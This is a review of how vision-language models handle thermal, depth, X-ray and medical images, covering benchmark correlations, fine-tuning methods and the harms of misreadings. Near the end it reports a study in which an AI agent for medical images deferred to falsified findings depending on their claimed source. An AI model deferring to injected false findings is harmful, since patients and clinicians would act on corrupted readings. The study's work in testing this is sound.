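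A few weak models account for much of the correlation. In BenchLMM, MiniGPT4-7B came last on both photographs and sensor images. In MultiTrust, two versions of MiniGPT-4 and the early model mPLUG-Owl averaged between 48% and 57% on perception, while the other 16 models averaged between 74% and 88%. Among those 16, perception and sensor scores have almost no correlation (0.09). Adding MultiTrust's two other basic tasks, locating an object and reading text, to the perception score raises the correlation to 0.34, but with only 16 models, neither figure is reliably different from zero.

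The seven-category average also combines opposite patterns. The three weakest models scored 15 or less on satellite and aerial images, which strengthens the correlation. But on images from road-facing cameras, the correlation with perception is −0.37. mPLUG-Owl answered 46.4% of the questions about objects correctly, yet its score of 52.8 on road images was the fourth best of the 21 models. It may have often chosen a driving action that was frequently correct. The negative correlation could also be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.70 to 0.10.

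Photograph scores are useful for ruling out very weak models, but much less useful for choosing between decent ones. Predicting the average sensor score for every one of BenchLMM's nine models gives a typical error of about 7.4 points, and using the photograph scores as well reduces it to about 6.2. In 10 of the 36 pairs of models, the model that did better on photographs did worse on sensor images.

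### Measuring robustness separately from general ability

A model can do well on unfamiliar images because it is accurate in general or because its accuracy drops unusually little when the images change. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on standard images and 75% on shifted ones, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

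To separate the two explanations, they plot many ordinary models by their two scores and fit a line. The line gives β(x), the score on shifted images that one would expect from a model scoring x on standard images. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above that line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the score on standard images and acc₂ is the score on shifted images. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, even if its scores are high.

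For BenchLMM's nine models, a straight-line fit gives

β(x) = 7.2 + 0.469x

LLaVA-13B scored 56.6 on photographs, so the line predicts a score of 33.7 on sensor images. It actually scored 41.4, so its effective robustness, the actual score minus the predicted one, is +7.7. InstructBLIP-13B's effective robustness is −4.0.

Effective robustness should be read alongside the raw scores, as LLaVA-13B and its successor, LLaVA-1.5-13B, show. According to BenchLMM, the two use the same encoder and language model, but the successor had more training data and other improvements to its training. It scored 18.0 points higher on photographs and 5.9 points higher on sensor images. The line predicts a gain of 8.4 points on sensor images, so effective robustness fell from 7.7 to 5.1 even though the newer model was better at both. The newer model is still the better choice of the two for reading sensor images.

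LLaVA-13B's +7.7 isn't exceptional either, because BenchLMM's models typically lie about 6 points from the line. Taori and colleagues fit their line on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, but using that scale here only changes the result to +8.1. A bigger problem is that BenchLMM asks different questions about photographs and scans, whereas Taori and colleagues chose test sets on which a perfect model should do about equally well. A model could therefore lie above BenchLMM's line because it knows more medicine, without being more robust to the change in appearance.

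Among image classifiers, the line often fits far better. Taori and colleagues tested 204 of them, and on a newly collected version of ImageNet, the fit for standard models was almost perfect (r² = 1.00). But the fit depends on how the images were chosen. ImageNet-A contains only images that one classifier got wrong. Models weaker than that classifier scored near chance on it, while scores rose steeply among stronger models, so the line bends sharply. OODBench also selected images on which its two scoring models did badly, so its results may relate to general scores in a similarly uneven way.

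In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained over 3,000 models to look for such lines in many more settings. They found close fits for pictures with artificial fog (R² = 0.990) and for satellite images taken in later years than the training images (R² = 0.984). Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

The clearest exception was detecting tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that scored 95% on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new one. Miller and colleagues attribute the differences between hospitals' slides largely to how each hospital stains and photographs tissue. Training on ImageNet photographs first did not strengthen the correlation between the two scores. Strongly altering the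 training images reduced the variation in scores at the new hospital but didn't remove it.

The result shows that models with the same score on familiar medical images can perform very differently on unfamiliar ones. These models were classifiers trained for one task, so vision-language models may behave differently.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on unfamiliar data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this, though their formal proof covers only linear classifiers. Captions that attribute a bright patch in a thermal image to sunlight would be one kind of noise, but it is not known whether they have this effect on vision-language models.

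### How instruction following changes a score

A model's score depends on both how well it reads the image and whether it answers in the expected form. Suppose two models each read 60% of the images correctly, and only correct answers in the expected form get credit. If the first model uses that form 95% of the time and the second 75% of the time, regardless of the image, they score 57% and 45%, a 12-point difference due entirely to the form of their answers.

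Some results in ThermEval are hard to explain except as failures to follow instructions. When asked whether an image was thermal or RGB, the smallest model, SmolVLM with 256 million parameters, scored 3% on one dataset and 10% on the other, while guessing would have scored 50%. The model would have had to tell the two kinds of image apart to choose the wrong answer nearly every time, so it more likely gave neither answer in most cases. ChartInstruct, one of the models built for charts, scored 0% when asked which of two people was hotter, although repeating either answer would have earned some credit. Shrivastava and colleagues used a language model to extract answers from badly formatted replies, but that would not have helped if the replies contained no answer.

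Long answers cause a different problem, because BenchLMM's grader compared each answer with a short reference such as "Go straight". A correct answer within a long explanation may not look much like that reference. This could be one reason the original grading agreed so poorly with human scores for GPT-4V's answers. Even with the new instructions and GPT-4 as the grader, the correlation with human scores was lower for GPT-4V (0.815) than for any of the other 12 models checked, compared with 0.992 for LLaVA-NeXT. Because the grading error differs between models, it can change their ranking.

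Refusals affect general scores too, so GPT-4V's general score in MultiTrust partly reflects its caution. It has no score for locating objects because it declined the task. It read text correctly in 46% of images, compared with 84% for Qwen-VL-Plus. Zhang, Huang and colleagues say its safeguards sometimes blocked it from reading numbers.

A model's bias toward one answer can also distort its general score. The correct answer to 40% of MultiTrust's questions about objects was "yes", so a model that always answered yes would score 40%. One version of MiniGPT-4 was strongly biased toward yes and scored 40.8%.

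Instruction following can also create a correlation between two tests that have no visual ability in common. Let P be a model's ability to read photographs, S its ability to read sensor images, and F the effect of following instructions on both scores:

photograph score = P + F
sensor score = S + F

If P, S and F are unrelated, the correlation between the two scores is

r = Var(F) / √[(Var(P) + Var(F)) · (Var(S) + Var(F))]

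where Var measures how much each quantity varies between models. If all three vary equally, r is 0.5, which is close to the 0.49 calculated from MultiTrust. Real models probably don't fit this simple picture, since P and S are likely to be related. But it shows that a moderate correlation can arise without any shared visual ability. Reporting the share of refusals and unusable answers next to each score would make the two effects easier to separate.

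### Do larger and newer models do better?

ThermEval includes several sizes or generations of the same model family, and comparing these is fairer than comparing one company's small model with another's large one. The table's first two columns give the mean absolute error in °C (lower is better), and the last two give the percentage of correct answers.

| Model family | Marked point | Body part | Hotter of two people | Ranking three body parts |
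|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 8B / 14B / 38B | 16.13 / 3.64 / 3.63 | 7.36 / 2.22 / 1.51 | 48 / 53 / 48 | 53 / 40 / 41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B / 32B | 2.88 / 3.83 | 2.14 / 1.94 | 44 / 37 | 32 / 35 |
| Gemini Pro, 2.5 / 3 | 3.26 / 1.86 | 2.32 / 1.47 | 57 / 74 | 63 / 61 |
| Gemini Flash, 2.5 / 3 | 4.64 / 2.04 | 3.45 / 1.65 | 52 / 55 | 57 / 51 |

Larger models did not reliably do better. The big improvement from InternVL3-8B to the 14B version probably has more to do with reading numbers than with interpreting heat, because the 8B model sometimes dropped the decimal point when it read the temperature scale. From 14B to 38B, only the estimates for body parts clearly improved. The larger Qwen2.5-VL was worse than the smaller one at two of the four tasks.

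With larger InternVL3 models, the average error in counting people fell only from 3.02 people to 2.93 on the FLIR road scenes. On LLVIP, it rose from 0.64 to 0.71 and then fell to 0.48. Shrivastava and colleagues nevertheless write that the larger models were markedly better at counting people.

Moving to the newer Gemini models made a much bigger difference, reducing the error at a marked point by 43% for Pro and 56% for Flash. Neither model got better at ranking body parts, though people also found that task difficult. Google doesn't publish the size of these models, so the improvement could come from more parameters, different training data or better training methods.

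ThermEval can't show how well general benchmark scores would have predicted these results, because it selected models partly for their strong performance on established benchmarks. A correlation tends to be weaker when all the models are fairly good. Leaving out a few weak models can remove most of the correlation, as the MultiTrust figures show.

Among the older models in VS-TDX, release date was a poor predictor of accuracy. Chung and colleagues list seven open models in order of release. The newest, Phantom-7B, answered 50.6% of the sensor questions about thermal images correctly, while the older VideoLLaMA2-7B answered 76.2% correctly, more than GPT-4o's 69.7%. On depth maps, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 19.3%, below the much older BLIP-2's 26.3%.

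VS-TDX also tests separately how well a model sees what is in a sensor image and how well it understands the sensor. Calculated from the published scores of all ten models, the correlation between the two is 0.86 for thermal images and 0.87 for X-rays, but only 0.16 for depth maps. All three figures are rough because there are only ten models. The low correlation for depth maps fits the earlier evidence that models misread them in a consistent way, since a model can recognise every object in a depth map and still mistake distance for fog. The high correlations are less useful to someone who has only photograph scores, because VS-TDX measured perception on the sensor images themselves.

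Newer models have made clear progress on medical images. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on RadLE's difficult cases. General ability probably helps more here than on thermal images, because RadLE requires a diagnosis and a stronger model can draw on more medical knowledge. If so, the gains overstate any improvement in reading the image.

The order of the leading models still changes with the task. On RadLE 2.0, it even depended on whether confidence counted.

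RGB-Th-Bench offers the closest recent comparison between thermal images and photographs, because all its questions were yes-or-no and answer format therefore matters less. GPT-4o scored highest on photographs, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher than GPT-4o when the questions also required a thermal image.

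## What improves performance, and at what cost?

General scores do not reliably predict how well a model will read sensor images, so switching to a higher-ranked model may not help. A user can instead reword the prompt, add examples or convert the image first, all without changing the model. Developers can fine-tune the model on sensor images or add new parts to it. Each method is less useful if it works for only one camera or dataset, or makes the model worse at reading ordinary photographs.

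### Naming the type of image in the prompt

BenchLMM (Cai et al., 2023) tested a prompt that told LLaVA-1.5-13B to identify the style of each image before answering the question about it. The model's average over the five kinds of sensor image rose from 47.3 to 51.8, which closed about a sixth of the gap to its score of 74.6 on photographs. Some of the gain may come from the grading, because an answer's wording as well as its content affected its score under BenchLMM's original method.

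In ThermEval, Shrivastava and colleagues tested four models with a simple prompt and with one that also described the type of image. The table shows how the description changed results for three of them. The rows for recognition and for comparing two people give the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give mean absolute error, where lower is better.

| Task | InternVL3-14B | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
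|---|---|---|---|
| Telling thermal from RGB (FLIR) | 96 → 97 | 95 → 96 | 71 → 96 |
| Which of two people is hotter | 51 → 50 | 40 → 41 | 41 → 51 |
| Counting people (FLIR) | 2.70 → 2.53 | 3.70 → 2.90 | 3.78 → 3.20 |
| Temperature at a marked point (°C) | 5.28 → 4.30 | 6.32 → 5.95 | 4.75 → 4.46 |
| Temperature at coordinates (°C) | 3.48 → 4.12 | 4.00 → 4.85 | 3.65 → 4.22 |
| Body part at 2 feet (°C) | 1.01 → 2.04 | 2.15 → 2.45 | 1.05 → 1.63 |

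Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 25-point gain in recognising thermal images may only mean that the added description fixed a problem with this particular simple prompt, because the same model reached 99% in ThermEval's main results without any description. BLIP-2, the fourth model, fell from 46% to 34% on the same task with the added description.

The counting results are more encouraging, because the error fell for all four models on both sets of street images. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that better prompts can correct superficial confusion about the type of image but can't make up for a lack of training on thermal data. The counting results suggest that this confusion also makes models fail to detect some people.

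The description harmed temperature estimates at least as much as it helped them. With it, the three models in the table did better at marked points but worse at points given by coordinates. They also did worse at estimating the temperature of a body part at every distance tested. The longer prompt may have shifted some models' default answers without changing how well they read the image.

Adding a description to the prompt can't make a model worse at reading ordinary photographs, since the user can leave it out for those. The same description can improve counting but make temperature estimates worse, so it needs testing on each task. A depth map needs a different description, including whether near surfaces are light or dark.

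### Showing labelled examples

Labelled examples in the prompt can help much more than a description. In the medical tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, adding eight labelled examples raised GPT-4's score on one set of chest radiographs by 39 points.

However, the examples have to resemble the images the model is asked to read. Zhang and colleagues found that the method was vulnerable when the examples came from a different source, had a different mix of categories or contained a misleading association. A model that sees six examples of pneumonia and two of healthy lungs may report pneumonia too often. If every diseased example comes from the same scanner, the model may mistake that scanner's contrast for a sign of disease.

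Including examples in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps its ordinary skills, but each question takes more computation. In Gemma 3, eight example images would add 2,048 visual tokens to the 256 for the image being asked about. Someone also has to label the examples, and for scans that has to be a specialist. A few depth maps with the near and far objects labelled would be easy to produce and might be enough to show the model which convention applies. Zhang and colleagues didn't test depth maps or thermal images.

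### Turning a thermal image into a photograph

Another approach that leaves the model unchanged is to use an image generator to turn the thermal image into something like a colour photograph, a more familiar kind of image. An ordinary vision-language model then answers questions about the result. *Thermo-VL* (Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) argues that the generator may invent visible details and suppress information that a photograph would not normally show.

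Let g(x) be the photograph-like version of a thermal image x. The vision-language model receives only g(x), so if

g(x₁) = g(x₂)

for two different thermal images, the model has no way to tell them apart. A car with a hot engine and one with a cold engine could produce the same picture, because a photograph doesn't show engine heat. The generator also has to choose colours for which the thermal image contains no evidence. If someone asks about the colour of a person's jacket, the model may correctly answer that it is red in the generated picture, yet the real jacket could be any colour.

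Translation is therefore better suited to naming objects than to judging temperatures. Thushara and colleagues' objection is a sound argument, but they don't compare their own model with a translation method, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

### Training against tempting wrong answers

Fine-tuning can teach a model what a sensor measures, but Chung and colleagues found a weakness in the ordinary method. It minimises the loss

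L = −log π(y⁺ | x)

where π(y⁺ | x) is the probability the model assigns to the right answer y⁺, given an image and question x. Wrong answers don't appear in this formula. "Heat from the engine makes the bonnet bright" and "light from the sun makes the bonnet bright" share most of their words, so training on the first can make the second more probable too. When the team tracked the probabilities during ordinary fine-tuning, right and wrong answers often became more probable together, and the wrong ones stayed ahead.

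Their remedy is to add a second loss that compares the right answer with several wrong ones:

1. Each answer y gets a score based on its average log-probability per token, r(x, y) = α · log π(y | x) / |y|. Here |y| is the number of tokens and α is 2. Without the division, longer answers would tend to score lower just because they have more tokens.
2. For each wrong answer y⁻, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − β), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the margin β is 0.2.
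3. Training averages this loss over three wrong answers and adds it to the ordinary loss.

If the average probability per token (the geometric mean) is 0.30 for the right answer and 0.40 for a wrong one, the second loss is 1.15. If training raises both probabilities by a quarter, to 0.375 and 0.50, the ordinary loss falls but the second loss stays at 1.15, because the ratio of the probabilities is the same. If training instead raises the right answer's probability to 0.40 and lowers the wrong one's to 0.30, the second loss falls to 0.52.

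With these settings, the margin corresponds to a per-token probability about 10% higher for the right answer than for the wrong one. It is a soft target, because the loss changes smoothly on both sides of it.

Chung and colleagues trained three models on 3,600 question-answer pairs about 600 images, 200 from each type of sensor. The table gives the percentage of VS-TDX's sensor questions that each model answered correctly before training, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning with the second loss.

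| Model | Thermal | Depth | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom-7B | 50.6 / 78.5 / 86.4 | 29.6 / 65.3 / 86.1 | 67.6 / 73.5 / 82.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8 / 80.6 / 85.7 | 19.3 / 30.6 / 59.8 | 64.4 / 84.2 / 86.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 50.4 / 69.4 / 82.0 | 28.7 / 49.7 / 77.8 | 65.0 / 73.7 / 78.1 |

The team reports an average gain of 8.89 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but that average also includes questions about the situation in the scene. The gain on the sensor questions alone is 13.2 points. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores in the table by 18.6 points on average, more than the second loss added, although Chung and colleagues call it "largely ineffective".

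The second loss added an average of 26.0 points on depth maps, 8.5 on thermal images and 4.9 on X-rays. The larger gain on depth maps fits the earlier evidence that models misread them in a consistent way, because penalising a wrong answer should help most when the model is strongly biased towards it.

Training with just one wrong answer per question provided most of the new method's benefit. On sensor questions about depth maps, Phantom-7B scored 65.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 80.2% with one wrong answer and 86.1% with three. Three existing methods that also learn from wrong answers scored 72.4% to 74.9%. With only 50 images per sensor, the new method did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning with 200 on thermal images and depth maps, and 8 points better on X-rays.

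### Do the gains reflect the sensor or the test?

The VS-TDX results may overstate what the models learned about sensors, because the same method produced the training and test questions. No image appears in both sets, but all the images came from the same 13 datasets, and the instructions for drafting right and wrong answers were the same. A model could learn to recognise the style of the wrong answers, and the second loss would reward it for doing so.

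Models can rely less on answer style in counting questions, since a wrong number has no particular style. Across all models and sensors, the complete method raised counting scores by only 5.4 points, compared with 31.7 on the sensor questions. Counting may also be harder to improve for other reasons, such as an encoder that blurs small objects together. Testing the trained models without the images would help show how much they rely on answer style.

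The evidence on unfamiliar cameras consists of a few examples. Chung and colleagues tested Phantom-7B on images from a thermal camera that wasn't used in training. After training, the model attributed cool patches on a road to vehicles that had recently left, and the trace of a cup to the temperature of the table. They report no scores for this camera, and they trained the model on all three sensors together, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on one sensor would help with another.

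General ability declined little, at least in Phantom-7B, the only model checked. Its score rose from 79.8 to 80.2 on MMBench, a general test, and from 47.8 to 49.3 on MMMU, which uses university-level questions about images. It fell from 2,126 to 2,113 on MME, another general test.

### Fine-tuning on measured temperatures

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model better at reading thermal images when the training data include real temperatures. Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the ThermEval benchmark's tasks, which reduced its average error from 2.88°C to 1.55°C at marked points and from 2.14°C to 1.03°C for body parts. Always answering with the average temperature would give an error of about 2.7°C at marked points, so the fine-tuned model must have learned to use the colour scale better. This small open model also beat Gemini 3 Pro on both tasks.

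Training cut the model's counting error on FLIR from 3.55 people to 1.85, close to the human error of 1.73. The model also improved at ranking three body parts by temperature, from 32% to 56%, two points above the human score.

However, when asked which of two people was hotter, the trained model scored only 58%, up from 44%, while humans scored 84%. A model that always gave the more common answer could score about 61%. A 1°C error in estimating a body part's temperature can reverse the order of two people whose temperatures are close, unless the model makes a similar error for both. Training on temperature estimates may therefore not be enough to teach comparisons.

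All the published scores for the trained model come from ThermEval's own tasks. The temperature questions use images of 35 people taken with one type of camera, so the model may have learned which skin temperatures are common in those images as well as how to read the scale. A fair test of whether the skill carries over would use other people and another type of camera. The trained model could still tell photographs from thermal images every time, but this is weak evidence that it still reads photographs as well as before.

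In the cabin-camera and medical models that Lerch, Kahl and their colleagues tested, accuracy gains from fine-tuning did not always carry over to another dataset or type of question.

### Adding an encoder for thermal images

Fine-tuning a standard model still leaves it with an encoder built for photographs. Thushara and colleagues added a second encoder for thermal images to Molmo-7B, an open vision-language model, and kept Molmo's own encoder and language model unchanged. The new encoder first learned to reconstruct infrared images with 75% of each image hidden. Most of these images were thermal, but some were near-infrared.

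Thermo-VL, the resulting model, takes a photograph and a thermal image of the same scene and divides both into matching patches. For each patch, it combines the thermal features with the question and the photograph's features to compute a correction ΔR:

R† = R + α · ΔR

R stands for the photograph's features, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each patch. When α is close to 0, the language model receives the photograph's features almost unchanged, and the thermal image has more influence as α increases.

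Using the question to decide what to take from the thermal image was the most important part of this design. Without it, accuracy on questions that require both images fell from 89.0% to 82.3%. This result is plausible because finding a pedestrian and comparing two warm engines require different parts of a thermal image.

Training Thermo-VL took about 34 hours on a single data-centre GPU. The table compares it with the original Molmo and with the best other general model in each test. The team did not train any of these comparison models on thermal images. The first three rows come from the team's own yes-or-no test, Thermo-VL-Bench, and the last two from RGB-Th-Bench.

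| Images (% correct) | Molmo-7B | Thermo-VL | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 88.7 | 88.7 | LLaVA-NeXT, 90.0 |
| Thermal image only | 81.2 | 82.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 86.3 |
| Both | 75.8 | 89.0 | LLaVA-NeXT, 85.9 |
| RGB-Th-Bench, photographs | 77.3 | 77.3 | InternVL2.5-8B, 79.7 |
| RGB-Th-Bench, pairs | 60.8 | 69.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 67.3 |

Thermo-VL's 13-point lead over Molmo with both images probably overstates how much better it reads thermal images. With only a thermal image, it led by just one point. Molmo received the two images one after the other and had not been trained on such pairs, so Thermo-VL's lead may come largely from having learned to combine them.

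RGB-Th-Bench offers better evidence that the gain carries over to other data, because a different team wrote its questions and took or collected its images. On questions about RGB-thermal image pairs, Thermo-VL scored 8.3 points higher than Molmo but only 1.9 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. There are 812 of these questions, so each score is uncertain by about three points either way. Switching from Molmo to Qwen2.5-VL-7B would have improved the score nearly as much as adding the thermal encoder did.

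The training data also limit what Thermo-VL could learn about heat. A program generated some of the thermal images by estimating from a photograph how the scene would look to a thermal camera. If the photograph doesn't show whether an engine is running, the program's estimate of the engine's heat is a guess. The questions for these images came from a collection written for the photographs alone, so a model could learn to answer them without using the thermal image.

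One of the training losses may have a similar effect:

L_align = (1/N) · Σ ‖Rₙ − Tₙ‖²

This loss penalises any difference between the thermal features T and the photograph's features R for the same patch, averaged over all N patches. This should make thermal features easier for Molmo's language model to use, but it also discourages the encoder from recording heat that the photograph doesn't show. Removing the loss lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on the team's yes-or-no questions that require both images. The loss might be less useful for estimating temperatures in degrees, which neither test measures.

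Thermo-VL's scores on photographs are identical to Molmo's, as expected if it bypasses the new parts when there is no thermal image. Freezing the original parts protects performance on photographs more dependably than fine-tuning does, even when fine-tuning changes scores only slightly. But users need two cameras whose images line up closely. Thushara and colleagues didn't test misaligned pairs, missing images or changes of sensor, and they describe Thermo-VL as a research prototype.

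### One model for several sensors

In *Beyond Omni*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) added eight kinds of sensor data to Qwen3.5, including depth maps, thermal images, radar and touch. Their model, UniSense, has versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Thermal images and depth maps share an encoder but have separate projectors. The first training stage connects the sensor features to captions describing physical information such as distance.

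The second stage adds small networks, called experts, to some layers of the language model. If F is the original network in one of these layers and h the features it receives, the output for sensor s becomes

h′ = F(h) + ΔF_s(h)

The experts for each sensor produce the correction ΔF_s, while F stays unchanged. Xiong and colleagues found that separate experts for each sensor worked better than a shared set on every sensor they compared. This suggests that training on one sensor can interfere with another, so adding a new sensor to UniSense would probably require new experts as well as new data.

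On SpatialBench, which asks about the position, number and size of objects, the 9-billion-parameter version of UniSense scored 68.0% and GPT-4o 65.3%. On position, UniSense scored 76.5% and GPT-4o 61.8%, but these percentages match a set of 34 questions, which would mean UniSense got only five more right. UniSense did worse on size comparisons, scoring 28.3% against GPT-4o's 40.0%, even though these questions should benefit most from knowing how far away objects are, since a distant object can look small in a photograph.

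The depth tests also supply a photograph with each depth map, so they don't show how much the depth map contributes to an answer. Some of the depth maps used in training were estimated from photographs. On a second depth test, RoboSpatial-Home, UniSense scored 80.5% without training on that test, compared with 78.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This is some evidence that UniSense's abilities carry over to new scenes, but the lead is small and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is an older model.

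For thermal images, UniSense scored 70.2% zero-shot on Infrared-Benchmark and 89.9% after fine-tuning. Infrared-LLaVA, a specialised model from 2024, scored 56.6% and 79.0%. Fine-tuning added almost 20 points to UniSense's score, which suggests that much of its best result depends on training for this kind of test. UniSense's thermal training data include material from the Infrared-LLaVA project, which also produced the benchmark, so the higher score is a poor guide to how well it would read images from other sources. The data also include thermal material from VS-TDX, another benchmark, which is therefore less useful for testing UniSense.

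Xiong and colleagues report that both training stages improved on their baseline in every test in this comparison, including thermal and depth tests. This is better evidence for UniSense's design than its lead over older models, because much of that lead could come from the newer Qwen3.5 model it is built on.

UniSense-9B also does well on ordinary images, scoring 87.5 on MMBench and 83.6 on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. Xiong and colleagues take these scores as a sign that training on sensor data preserved its general abilities. But they compare UniSense with other companies' models, and it also had extra training on images and speech before the sensor data. They would have to compare its scores from just before and just after the sensor training to find out whether that training made the model worse at any ordinary task.

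## What harm can a misreading do, and can it be caught?

Even a well-trained model misreads some images. Whether a misreading hurts anyone depends on three further steps: the model gives no sign of the error, a person or a machine acts on the answer, and no later check catches it in time. The probability of harm from one reading is then

P(harm) = P(error) × P(no warning | error) × P(reliance | error, no warning) × P(no check in time | error, no warning, reliance)

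Suppose a model misreads 10% of images and gives no warning in 80% of those cases. If users act on half of these unflagged errors and later checks miss half of those, 2% of readings end in harm. Halving any one factor halves that rate, so a less accurate model with a good check can be safer than a more accurate one without it. The factors also affect each other, because people check less carefully when a model is usually right.

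Not every error harms the patient. *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* counts a wrong diagnosis as harmful if it would delay treatment of an urgent condition such as a stroke, confuse a benign lesion with a malignant one, or lead to an unnecessary procedure such as a brain biopsy.

### Who relies on the answer

A patient who uploads a scan to a chatbot has the least protection, because if the model wrongly calls the scan normal, the patient may stay at home and no doctor sees the image again. People also have trouble using chatbots for health questions without images. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes an experiment in which people consulted chatbots about written medical scenarios. They identified the condition about a third of the time, and 43% chose the right next step,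 such as going to an emergency department.

A radiologist who edits a draft report looks at the same image before signing, so an error in the draft reaches the patient only if the radiologist misses it too.

At an airport, a knife that the software misses is more likely to get through if the software clears bags without a screener looking at them than if it only marks suspicious objects and a screener still looks at every bag. Prohibited objects are rare, so most alarms are false and screeners may learn to dismiss them. Many airports already insert images of weapons into real scans to keep screeners alert, and they could use the same method to test how screeners respond to a model.

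In a vehicle, a misreading has to be caught within seconds. A driver can brake when the software misreads the road, but may react too late if they have stopped paying attention. If a cabin camera misses drowsiness, the drowsy driver is the one who would have to notice that the warning is missing.

### An example with 10,000 radiographs

Suppose a model reads 10,000 radiographs, and 2% of the patients have a condition. It detects 80% of the cases (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the other patients (its specificity).

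| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports it | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Model doesn't report it | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model misses 40 cases and raises 980 false alarms. Only 160 of its 1,140 alarms, about 14%, are true. Its result is correct for 89.8% of patients. A model that never reported the condition would be correct for 98% but would find none of the cases.

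A false alarm leads to a second look, and sometimes to a further scan or a biopsy. If a radiologist spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes 95 hours, about 82 of them spent on healthy patients. A missed case may not get a second look, because 99.5% of the model's negative results are correct and a busy department has good reason to trust them.

### What happens when people rely on a wrong reading

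Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. The clearest measurements of it in radiology come from conventional or simulated software for mammograms (breast X-rays), not from vision-language models.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

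At these rates, a radiologist would find about 28 of the 40 cases the software missed in the example if she worked alone, but only about 16 if she used the software, so she would miss about 12 or 13 more. The software could still reduce the total number of misses if its correct alarms on the other 160 cases led her to find at least 13 that she would have overlooked alone.

The study doesn't prove that the software caused the whole drop. The readers' specificity also rose, from 21% to 39%, on 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly flagged. Readers becoming less willing to call anyone back in the second round could explain both changes, and no group read the cases twice without AI to rule this out. The eye-tracking results do fit automation bias, because readers fixated slightly less often on the missed cancers with AI than without it (0.44 against 0.47 times per second). The software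 was also wrong by design in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a clinic would accept.

In an earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested grades for 50 mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists graded the mammograms correctly.

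| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these cases right. No real software produced the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how often a product in use would mislead them.

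The source of the advice may matter less than its content. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. In the paper's own pilot, an AI agent for medical images was given falsified findings, and its deference to them depended on their claimed source. The labels were less cleanly controlled than in Gaube's experiment, but the result is a reason for caution about using one model to check another.

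Language models can also make a wrong answer look well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians text-only questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, saw a model's answer with citations, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also abandoned 23 right ones.

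In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because a physician already inclined to accept an answer may also judge its sources more favourably. The result still shows that answering first does not fully protect people from wrong advice.

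### Reported cases and current use

Reports of chatbots misreading real scans are mostly anecdotes. After Elon Musk invited users of X to upload medical images to his company's chatbot Grok, physicians posted some of its mistakes. Fortune (2026) reports that Grok mistook a textbook case of tuberculosis for a herniated disc or a narrowed spinal canal, and a mammogram of a benign cyst for an image of testicles. A doctor would notice these errors at once, but a patient might miss the tuberculosis error. Nobody knows how many scans Grok read correctly, so these cases don't show its error rate.

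In the best-known lawsuit over medical advice from a chatbot, Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges in his complaint that GPT-4o dismissed his dizziness and unstable blood pressure and advised him to rest in a recliner, and that he then nearly died from blood clots in his lungs. Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* notes that he had also shared imaging with the chatbot, but the harm he alleges came from its advice about symptoms rather than a misread image. His claims are not court findings.

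None of these accounts documents an injury from a misread scan. That is weak reassurance, because if a chatbot overlooked a patient's cancer, the patient might never learn of the mistake, and a doctor who found the cancer later might not know that a chatbot had been consulted. Engadget's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor* reports OpenAI's figure that 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, but not how many of them upload images.

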